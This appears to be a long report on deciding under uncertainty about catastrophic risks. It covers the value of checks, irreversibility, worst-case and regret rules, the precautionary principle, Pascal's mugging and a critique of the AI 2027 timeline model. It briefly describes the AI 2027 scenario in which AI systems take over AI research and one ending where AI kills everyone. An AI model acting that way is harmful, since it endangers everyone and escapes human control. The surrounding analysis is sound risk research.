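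In 1966, the engineer Ronald Howard showed how to calculate the value of a check (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). He imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal any unknown quantity. No real study can do better, so the clairvoyant's value is an upper limit on the value of any study. In the worked example, checking the forecast is worth at most 3,000 units.

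Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Without more information, the company can expect a profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add 1/96, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can then control whether it wins.

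For the same reason, checkers can easily spend their time on the wrong uncertainty. Suppose the risk might be either 4 or 12 percent if the forecast in the worked example is sound. A study that settled which figure was right would remove a lot of uncertainty, but the government would act in either case. The government would do better to pay for a study of whether the forecast is sound.

### Imperfect checks and when to stop

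Suppose the reviewers reach the right verdict 80 percent of the time, whether or not the forecast is sound. If they reject the forecast, the chance that it is sound falls from 60 to 27 percent, and the risk falls from 5 to about 2.5 percent, which is still above the 2 percent threshold. The government would act whatever the reviewers concluded, so their review is worth nothing.

A rejection would change the decision only if the reviewers were right more than about 86 percent of the time. If they are right 90 percent of the time, their review is worth 900 units, and waiting for it is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than about 4 percent of the measure's benefit. But if the measure costs 22,000 units, even a review with 80 percent accuracy is worth about 4,100 units, because a rejection would then lead the government not to act.

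The type of mistake also matters. Accepting an unsound forecast wastes 7,500 units, while rejecting a sound one gives up 30,000. A check by reviewers who caught only 71 percent of unsound forecasts but never rejected a sound one would be worth 2,130 units, more than twice as much as a check by reviewers who were right about 90 percent of sound forecasts and 90 percent of unsound ones.

Two weak reviews can be useful even if one isn't. If two independent reviewers, each right 80 percent of the time, both reject the forecast, the risk falls to about 1.1 percent and the government should hold off. The pair is worth 1,200 units. If the first reviewer accepts the forecast, a rejection from the second would only bring the chance that it is sound back to 60 percent, and the government would still act. So the government needs the second review only if the first reviewer rejects the forecast, which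 happens 44 percent of the time. If each review delays the measure, this approach is worthwhile as long as the delay from a single review loses less than 4.4 percent of the benefit. If the government always waited for both, the limit would be 2.6 percent.

In sequential testing, observers decide after each result whether to continue. The statistician Abraham Wald set out his theory of it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). To compare two hypotheses, observers choose two limits in advance. After each observation, they calculate how many times as probable the results so far are under one hypothesis as under the other, and stop when this ratio crosses either limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

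People may keep checking until they get the answer they want. Wald's method limits this danger. If a hypothesis is false, the chance that the results will ever favor it by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, however long the testing goes on. But this holds only if the observers count every result and know how probable each result is under both hypotheses. For reviews of a forecast, they would have to know how often reviewers make the same mistakes, because a second rejection adds little evidence if the second reviewer tends to miss the same things as the first.

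### Actions and harms that can't be undone

The value of waiting depends on whether people can undo the action. If the government in the example could get its 10,000 units back after a false alarm, it would have little reason to wait. Economists began to study this problem in the 1970s, in work on wilderness and forests. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered development that would permanently destroy a natural area. Preserving the area for now has extra value, because people may learn more about what it is worth and can still develop it later. The OECD calls this quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

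In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Claude Henry (1974) proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. His example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners in this report's worked example would make the same mistake if they considered only the 5 percent estimate and overlooked that the true figure is either 8 or 0.5 percent and that a check could reveal which.

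Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives a rule for such cases: an investor should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the worked example, deferring costs 24,000 × d and the information is worth 3,000, so the rule gives the same limit of 12.5 percent.

Catastrophes can be irreversible too, which favors acting early. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) weighs this against the benefit of waiting before spending money that can't be recovered. In its example, a pollution policy costs $2 billion. The pollution now does $20 of damage per ton each year, and in ten years society will learn whether the lasting figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. Adopting the policy now is worth $500 million more than never adopting it.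 But waiting ten years, and adopting it only if the damage proves high, is worth $87 million more than adopting it now.

That result assumes that 2 percent of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. If only 1 percent does, the harm lasts longer, and acting now beats waiting by $162 million. A fairly small change in how long the damage lasts therefore reverses the advice.

Pindyck also replaced the damage figures of $10 and $30 with $0 and $40, which have the same average, and the advantage of waiting rose to $506 million. The increase comes entirely from the low figure, because society would adopt the policy anyway if the damage proved high. Likewise, all of the check's value in the worked example comes from the 40 percent chance that it exposes a false alarm.

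Pindyck's model makes waiting look safer than it would be with an existential risk. In the model, if society waits and the damage proves high, it suffers ten more years of pollution and can then adopt the policy, but nobody can adopt a policy after extinction. The case for waiting also depends on information arriving by itself. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development whether or not they developed anything. If nobody is working on a check, waiting brings all the harms of delay and no information.

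### Acting while the check goes on

A government can often avoid the choice between acting and checking. Suppose it adopts the measure at once, starts the check on the same day, and cancels the measure if the forecast proves unsound. How well this works depends on how much of the cost it can recover:

| Share of the cost recoverable | Value of acting now and checking | Waiting is better only if it loses less than |
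|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | 15,000 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 16,000 | 8.3% |
| 80% | 17,200 | 3.3% |
| 100% | 18,000 | Never better |

If a government can fully reverse an action and recover everything it gave up, it can act before a perfect check is finished, still get the check's full benefit, and lose nothing to delay. A ban on creating mirror bacteria is nearly this reversible, but dismantling nuclear arsenals isn't.

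When the main measure is hard to reverse, cheaper preparations can reduce the loss from waiting for another check. Suppose waiting would lose 20 percent of the measure's benefit. Waiting would then be worth 13,200 units, less than the 15,000 from acting now. If the government could cut the loss to 5 percent by spending 1,000 units on preparations, waiting would be worth 15,800 after that expense. The preparations might be drawing up plans, training staff or ordering parts that take a long time to make. They would be worth paying for even though they would not prevent the catastrophe by themselves.

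For a new technology, a partial measure might be to limit how fast it grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, separate what people learn by expanding a technology from what they learn as time passes. Expansion produces information quickly but can't be undone if the news is bad. Waiting is safer but delays the benefits. They study a company that knows more than its regulator and cares too little about harm to others. In their model, the regulator gets the best guarantee against the worst case by capping growth in each period and adjusting the cap as it learns.

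The model assumes that a technology used at a modest scale does only modest harm. It suits dangers that increase with use and give some warning before they become catastrophic. A growth cap would not make mirror bacteria safe, because a single escaped bacterium could multiply on its own.

Temporary measures also have a weakness. Pindyck notes that if firms and consumers expect a policy to end, they will probably put off some of the investments it is meant to encourage. Less money is then at stake if the policy ends, but the policy also gives less protection while the check is under way.

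### When the forecast is reassuring

When a forecast is reassuring, waiting for another check means postponing the risky activity, so delay deprives people of its benefits rather than leaving them exposed to a danger. Suppose an experiment is worth 500 units. Its safety argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000 units. The expected loss is 100 units, so going ahead at once has an expected value of 400. A perfect check would let the experimenters cancel if they found a flaw, raising the expected value to 495. Waiting for the check is worthwhile if the delay reduces the experiment's value by less than about 19 percent.

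Here higher stakes do increase the need for checking. If the catastrophe is ten times worse than first assumed, the expected loss is 1,000 units, and the experiment shouldn't go ahead without a check. A check that catches 90 percent of flaws and never rejects a sound argument would reduce the expected loss to about 100, which is low enough to proceed. If the catastrophe is a hundred times worse than first assumed, the expected loss after one such check is still about 1,000, so the experiment needs a second, independent check. Each tenfold increase in the stakes requires another check of this quality, unless the benefits rise too.

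Delaying a particle collider by a year would probably sacrifice little of its scientific value, so physicists can usually wait for a check before they start. At Brookhaven, the check that found the flaw in the safety case came five years after the collider started.

Delay does more harm when the activity might save lives. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and counts the deaths of roughly 170,000 people every day among the harms of waiting. If a successful launch raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 to 1,400 years, launching immediately would increase the life expectancy of people now alive even if it had almost a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

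Bostrom concludes that developers should sometimes delay launch, because waiting may make the system safer. One version of his model adds tests, each of which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Developers do best if they launch early after a series of passes and keep working after failures. This requires a rule for responding to test results rather than a launch date chosen in advance. But the tests are weak and usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

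The 97 percent figure depends on counting only people already alive, as Bostrom acknowledges. Including future generations makes extinction much worse but hardly changes the harm from a year's delay, so much longer checks become worthwhile. In earlier work, Bostrom had found that even very long delays could be justified on that view if they lowered existential risk. Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead* that the kind of acceleration Bostrom's new paper mostly favors is abhorrent in present circumstances.

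The benefit of postponing AI also depends on what researchers achieve in the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that, at full speed, takes 18 months to go from fully automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The model allows up to 12 months of delay. Under one policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development. By then it has more computing power, so it can match the original pace with a smaller share of it and put the rest into safety research.

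If safety research is just productive enough for this policy to stay within its limits on both risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose all the value of the company's services over the first two years, and 13 percent of it over five years. The inputs come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. A pause stops the danger from building stronger models, but models already in use remain dangerous. If safety research achieves little, slower development mainly gives those models more time to cause a catastrophe.

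## How much confidence should high stakes demand when no probability is trusted?

Calculating the value of a check requires probabilities that people trust, and for many existential risks there are none. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Cass Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) gives the example of people who know that an action could have any of five bad outcomes but know almost nothing about how likely each one is. *Introduction* (Weisbach, 2015), an essay on legal decisions, treats Knightian uncertainty, deep uncertainty and ambiguity as synonyms. Deep uncertainty here also covers cases where the parties have models and probabilities but can't agree on which are right. The possible impact of asteroid 2024 YR4 on the Earth was a risk in Knight's sense, because three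 centers could compute its probability from the same observations. The amount of soot that burning cities would send into the stratosphere is deeply uncertain.

When officials cannot estimate how likely a danger is, they sometimes leave it out of their analysis, which in practice treats its probability as zero. Farber (2011) notes in *Uncertainty* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk.

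In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued that people can reasonably treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, gives an Ellsberg-style example with two urns that contain only black and white balls. Someone has watched a million draws from one urn, half of them black, and knows nothing more about the other. One half is a natural estimate of the chance of black in both, but many people would rather bet on the sampled urn, whichever color they have to bet on. No single probability of black in the other urn fits both preferences. Preferring the sampled urn for a bet on black implies that the chance of black in the other urn is below one half, and preferring it for a bet on white implies the same about white, but the two chances must add up to 1.

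Hill thinks such caution can be reasonable in more serious decisions. Suppose a doctor thinks two patients each have a two-thirds chance of having a disease, but one patient's tests all agree and the other's conflict. The doctor might well hesitate longer before giving the second patient an invasive treatment.

### Does the cost of a mistake change how much evidence is enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can decide whether evidence is strong enough without deciding how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the remaining risk of error, which philosophers call inductive risk, is tolerable. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

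If wrongly accepting a hypothesis causes a loss of A and wrongly rejecting it causes a loss of R, accepting it has the lower expected loss when its probability is above A/(A + R). If wrongly accepting the buckles is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, the threshold is 80 percent. If the ratio for the drug is 999 to 1, the threshold for the hypothesis that it is safe is 99.9 percent.

Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form. The physicists' 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere contains no such probability.

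Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children and a veterinarian to pet monkeys, and a mistake would be much worse with the children. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the batch once and for all, its verdict will suit one of them at the expense of the other. Always applying the standard for children would be too strict for the monkeys. If the laboratory reports a probability instead, the doctor and the veterinarian can each apply their own threshold.

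Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

Jeffrey's division of labor works well when the probability is reliable, but much less well for a forecast like the 0.11 percent chance of a leak from the Kansas animal laboratory. To get that number, the assessors had to choose rates of human error, and a wrong choice could make the laboratory look too safe or too dangerous. So before officials received the figure, the assessors had already decided, perhaps without noticing, which of these mistakes to risk. Reporting a range and the reasons for it would leave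 more of that decision to the officials, though someone would still have to choose its limits.

### What the rules recommend

Return to the catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000,000 units and the measure that costs 10,000 and halves the risk. Suppose nobody trusts a more precise estimate of the risk than "between 0.1 and 10 percent". The action threshold of 2 percent lies inside that range, so comparing expected losses doesn't settle the matter:

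| Choice | Expected loss if the risk is 0.1% | Expected loss if the risk is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10,500 | 60,000 | 9,500 |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |

The worst-case rule judges each option by its expected value under the least favorable probability in the range. It recommends acting, because an expected loss of 60,000 is better than one of 100,000. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), worked out which preferences lead to this rule. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks every option f by

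V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P

One axiom is that a person indifferent between two gambles should like a mixture of them at least as much as either. With the unsampled urn, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or white gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so someone who dislikes unknown probabilities can prefer the toss to either bet.

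Jeffrey thought a closely related rule, from the statistician Abraham Wald, was extremely pessimistic. Anyone who follows it acts as if a malevolent Nature chose the probabilities that would hurt them most. Because people fear different outcomes, each would be assuming that the world is hostile to them in particular. Jeffrey allowed that extreme caution is sometimes wise but thought that nobody had explained when. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls choosing by the worst case a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

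Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best available choice. The largest regret from acting is 9,500 units, if the risk is 0.1 percent, while the largest from doing nothing is 40,000, if the risk is 10 percent. Under this rule, acting is the better choice.

The two rules give different results if the measure costs 49,000 units. At a risk of 10 percent, acting would give an expected loss of 99,000, slightly less than the 100,000 from doing nothing, so the worst-case rule recommends acting. But acting could now cause a regret of 48,500, while the regret from doing nothing could not exceed 1,000. The worst-case rule looks unreasonable here because following it would bring a tiny improvement in one case and a large loss in most of the others.

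Whoever sets the ends of the range has great influence over what both rules recommend. With the original measure, the worst-case rule recommends acting if the top of the range is above 2 percent, whatever the bottom is. Minimax regret recommends acting if the midpoint is above 2 percent. A check that lowered the top from 10 to 1.5 percent would reverse both recommendations, while one that raised the bottom from 0.1 to 1 percent would change neither. Reviewers should therefore examine most closely the argument for the highest figure that anyone takes seriously.

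No rule is generally accepted. Sunstein describes the end of his 2024 essay as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

### Hill's confidence approach

Hill objects that the worst-case rule uses the same set of probabilities whatever is at stake. Someone who considers every possible mixture of balls when betting a billion dollars on the unsampled urn would have to be just as cautious when betting one dollar. Hill proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence people should have in a belief before they rely on it.

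To apply this idea, people need a series of nested ranges instead of one. For example, their best estimate of the risk might be 1 percent, and they might be fairly confident that it is between 0.5 and 3 percent, but very confident only that it is between 0.1 and 10 percent. Climate scientists already report some estimates in a similar way. In the assessment that Hill (2025) cites in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, scientists' best estimate of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 3°C. They had high confidence that the warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C.

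The stakes determine which range to use, and a decision rule then has to be applied to that range. Hill discusses two possibilities. One is to apply the worst-case rule. The other is to require unanimity, so that an option wins only if it is better at every probability in the range. In the example, they give these results:

| Confidence that the stakes demand | Range of risk | Worst-case version | Unanimity version |
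|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Medium | 0.5–3% | Act | No verdict |
| High | 0.1–10% | Act | No verdict |

If every amount were a thousandth as large, a government might reasonably rely on its best estimate and do nothing. With 1,000,000 units at stake, it may not be confident enough that the risk is below 2 percent. Under the worst-case version, it should then act. The unanimity version doesn't settle the choice, because acting is better if the risk is above 2 percent and worse if it is below.

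For a government without a verdict, waiting amounts to choosing not to act. It could use the worst-case rule to decide instead. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* shows how the two tests can fit together. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. In the example, acting passes only the second test, so a government that acts can't claim that everyone who accepts the range should agree.

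A check can produce a unanimous verdict only if it puts the whole range on one side of the threshold. Narrowing the range from 0.1–10 percent to 1–5 percent would be a considerable scientific achievement, but the government would still have no verdict because the threshold would lie inside the new range. A cheaper measure could produce a unanimous verdict without a narrower range. If a measure cost 400 units and halved the risk, it would be worth adopting at any risk above 0.08 percent. The whole original range is above that figure, so under the unanimity version the government should adopt the measure on the evidence already available.

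Critics of such rules worry that people whose beliefs don't fit a single probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Hill replies that such people can avoid this by refusing to name one price at which they would both buy and sell a bet. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and 20 white ones. It doesn't seem irrational for a cautious person to pay at most $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million if the next ball is black, and to sell the same bet for no less than $800,000. Nor does it seem irrational for that person to pay well over 10 cents for a bet on black that wins $1.

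Hill's approach also keeps Jeffrey's division of labor without requiring a precise probability. Experts supply the nested ranges, and policymakers decide how much confidence the stakes demand. But someone deciding how much to check a forecast most needs to know how evidence should build confidence, and Hill sets that question aside. For example, agreement among experts who rely on the same data should not be enough to move a range from medium to high confidence.

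### Testing a plan against many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, which is a procedure rather than a formula for choosing. Analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it would fail, whereas they usually agree on the probabilities first and then look for the best plan.

Analysts first list the possible plans, the uncertain quantities and the results that people care about. They then run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations of assumptions and search the results for conditions the failures share, such as a high risk combined with a late warning. They use these findings to revise the plan and run the model again. Decision-makers can then see which plans do acceptably well across most of the combinations and what each plan gives up. They need to consider probabilities only for the few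 conditions that affect the choice between the remaining plans.

In the example, the procedure might lead to a plan that nobody had proposed at first. Suppose the government spends 1,000 units on monitoring and adopts the measure only if it learns that the risk is above 2 percent, by which time the delay has lost a tenth of the measure's benefit. The expected losses would be:

| Plan | Risk 0.1% | Risk 1% | Risk 4% | Risk 10% | Largest regret |
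|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Act now | 10,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 9,500 |
| Monitor first | 2,000 | 11,000 | 33,000 | 66,000 | 6,000 |

Monitoring first is not the best plan at any of these risk levels, but it is always close to the best. Its maximum regret is now the lowest of any plan, although acting at once still ranks first under the worst-case rule.

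The search for failures would then show that if the risk is 10 percent and the monitors miss it, the plan's expected loss is 101,000 units, which is worse than doing nothing. The plan therefore depends on whether the danger gives a warning that monitors can detect in time. Specialists may be able to answer that question, which is narrower than how likely the catastrophe is. For a self-replicating organism that could spread before anyone noticed, the answer might be no.

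The procedure can test only the futures the model can produce, so it would not reveal an error shared by every run, such as a wrong amount of soot in a nuclear winter model. Someone also has to decide what counts as acceptable, so the value judgments Rudner wrote about remain, though they are easier to see.

### Can the precautionary principle forbid everything?

Many governments have adopted some form of the precautionary principle, but its versions demand very different things. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that if there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

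Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, uses a classification by Richard Stewart, a law professor, that separates four versions:

| Version | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty must not rule out regulation |
| Margin of safety | Regulators keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm |
| Best available technology | People use the best technology to control an uncertain danger unless they show that there is no appreciable risk |
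| Prohibition | Regulators ban an activity with uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters show that there is no appreciable risk |

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle as sensible truisms. He objects that the strong ones forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. A ban on nuclear power removes the danger of an accident but may increase the use of coal and therefore global warming. Long trials protect patients from unsafe drugs but keep effective ones from people who need them. According to Sunstein, people overlook this problem because they notice only some of the dangers, often the new or vivid ones.

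The objection also applies to existential risks. A strong version of the principle would require the nuclear powers to dismantle their arsenals, because using them might cause a nuclear winter. It would also forbid disarmament if there were any plausible chance of it leading to a major war.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the principle by limiting it to cases where nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, taking it requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that almost any sensible rule would recommend the precaution in such cases, so they give little guidance about harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also rejects Gardiner's version, arguing that a few practices from navigation better match people's intuitions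 about precaution.

A ban on creating mirror bacteria comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions, because it would require giving up little and would prevent the danger if everyone obeyed it. The measure in the worked example falls far short, because it leaves half of the risk in place.

Steel's revised precautionary principle keeps the idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction, but it also requires precautions to be proportional. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that justifies it does not also recommend against it. Among consistent precautions, people should prefer the less costly ones. Steel allows the required evidence, the severity of the harm and the type of precaution to vary from case to case.

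A rule that governments should avoid any policy that might plausibly cause a nuclear war can't justify sudden disarmament by one side if that might plausibly cause a war too. It could justify better protection against accidental launches, provided that this created no comparable danger. Requiring this consistency answers Sunstein's charge that the principle forbids everything, because a government can look for a precaution that passes the same test. If it finds none, Steel's principle gives no more guidance than Hill's unanimity rule. People can also disagree about whether a precaution is dangerous enough to fail the test, so both the threat and the proposed precaution need checking.

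### Who has to prove what?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares OpenAI's decision about whether to release GPT-5, which was then about to come out, with a taxi driver's offer to jump the gap in a bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström acknowledges that a new model may do far more good than saving five minutes, and that no reliable estimate of its risk exists. But the release could endanger eight billion people instead of four, and unlike the taxi passengers, they are not asked. He concludes that developers should have to demonstrate convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small.

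The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. He puts his own at 2 percent, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his own parameter, but says it is far below the current risk, which he believes is more than 10 percent.

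He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent. To keep the total at 2 percent, each release would have to stay below about 0.06 percent. This calculation assumes that surviving one release is no evidence about the risk of the next. If survival is evidence that similar models are safe, later releases of such models carry less risk, but a much more capable model could carry more.

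Consent is harder to apply than the taxi example suggests. If everyone on Earth could veto a project, almost no large project could go ahead. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

The burden of proof determines what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. If postponing a dangerous activity does little harm, it makes sense to put most of the burden on the people who want to start it. They usually have the best access to the data, and they can afford tests. The case is weaker if delay would cause deaths, and it is unclear how to apply the rule to existing dangers, such as today's nuclear arsenals.

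As Sunstein observes, everything depends on what the people with the burden of proof have to show. No physicist could prove that a collider carries no risk. It would be more reasonable to demand an argument that the risk is below a stated limit, with calculations that outsiders have repeated and a hostile team has failed to refute. People who want an activity to stop should also have to show something, but less. They could describe how the harm would happen in enough detail for others to check. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that a doom scenario must be minimally plausible before it warrants precautions, a condition others have called an "anti-paranoia requirement".

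### Pascal's mugging

Without some such requirement, anyone could demand a precaution by describing a large enough disaster. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a huge reward the next day. If Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), the mugger can promise a reward worth a quintillion (10¹⁸) wallets. The expected value is then 1,000 wallets, so Pascal should accept if he maximizes expected value. However small a chance Pascal assigns, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to offset it.

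Forecasts of extinction can take the same form. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including the 10¹⁶ people who, by one of Bostrom's estimates, might live on Earth in the future raises the figure to 10 billion. Larger estimates, which assume that humanity settles other galaxies, would make even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction equivalent to trillions of deaths. People would then hardly dare to cross the street, because that too might start a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 very seriously but is not prepared to forbid a one-in-a-million risk because of that figure alone.

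One response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. This avoids Pascal's mugging, but it makes the decision depend on how people divide up the danger. With a cutoff of one in a million, a government would ignore ten separate hazards that each had a 1 in 2 million chance of causing extinction, but it would have to act if someone described them as a single hazard with a chance of about 1 in 200,000.

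Another remedy is to limit how much any outcome can matter, so that beyond some point a larger reward or disaster adds almost nothing. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) shows that every theory, including those that adopt such remedies, must accept one of three troubling results: it recommends giving up any sure good for a tiny enough chance of a vast one, it sometimes permits people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or it denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

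Pascal could also argue that the promise becomes less believable as it grows. If multiplying the reward by 1,000 makes the mugger at least 1,000 times less likely to pay, a bigger promise gains the mugger nothing. People apply a form of the same caution when they shrink alarming estimates towards a prior. The argument is a good reply to someone who keeps raising the offer without giving any new reason to believe it, but credibility may not always fall that fast. Applied too rigidly, the argument would also lead people to dismiss good evidence of a real danger just because the danger was large.

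Hill's worst-case version is especially vulnerable to a mugger if people take the stakes from the mugger's claim. Threatening a larger disaster raises the stakes, which widens the range of probabilities to consider and can bring in a higher chance that the threat is real. People should therefore base the stakes on outcomes they have some independent reason to think are possible.

Pascal's mugger would make the same promise whether or not it was true, so hearing it gives almost no evidence either way. But biologists can test many of the claims behind the warning about mirror bacteria without making the organism. If those claims proved false, the warning would be much weaker, however many lives were supposedly at stake.

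## What did outside checks of AI timeline forecasts find?

The predicted date in a warning about AI determines how long people have to check its other claims. In April 2025, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

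AI 2027's authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for powerful AI to arrive, but that doesn't mean they thought it would probably arrive by then. It could not arrive before the day of the forecast but might take decades, so the median date was later than the most likely one. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives April 2025 medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland for AI that equals top experts at virtually all mental work.

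### The model behind the story

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) made the calculations in *Timelines Forecast*, where they tried to predict when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI system that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and is efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5 percent of its computing power.

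Their simpler method extends a trend that the testing organization METR had measured. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In early 2025 the best model completed 15-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, and horizons had been doubling every few months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years on METR's tests, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Although one requirement was 80 times the other, both forecasters arrived at a median forecast of 2027.

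The second method, which they preferred, starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the months needed to overcome each remaining obstacle, such as handling large codebases. The original report already included an outside check of this method by professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who ran it with their own estimates. They allowed about 18 months for AI to learn to work without ready-made feedback, compared with Lifland's six and Jurkovic's three. FutureSearch's median was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

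This check tested the model's inputs but not its structure, and FutureSearch used Lifland's range for the RE-Bench date. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 – Not So Fast* adds that working within a framework makes it hard to consider every factor.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal, the computational physicist and blogger quoted earlier on anchoring, published a much deeper check of the model. The model's code was public and only about 300 lines long, so titotal could compare it with the write-up, derive an equation the write-up left out, and fit other curves to the same data.

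The most serious objection was to the "superexponential" curve, to which Lifland gave a 45 percent chance and Jurkovic 40 percent. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

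As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Starting from March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Months at a constant 4.5 per doubling | Months on the superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | About 130 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | About 130,000 working years | 135 | 43.1 |
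| 40 | About 140 million working years | 180 | 44.3 |

The formula for the 45 months does not include the initial horizon. A Reddit user tested this by changing that horizon in the forecast's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still about the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

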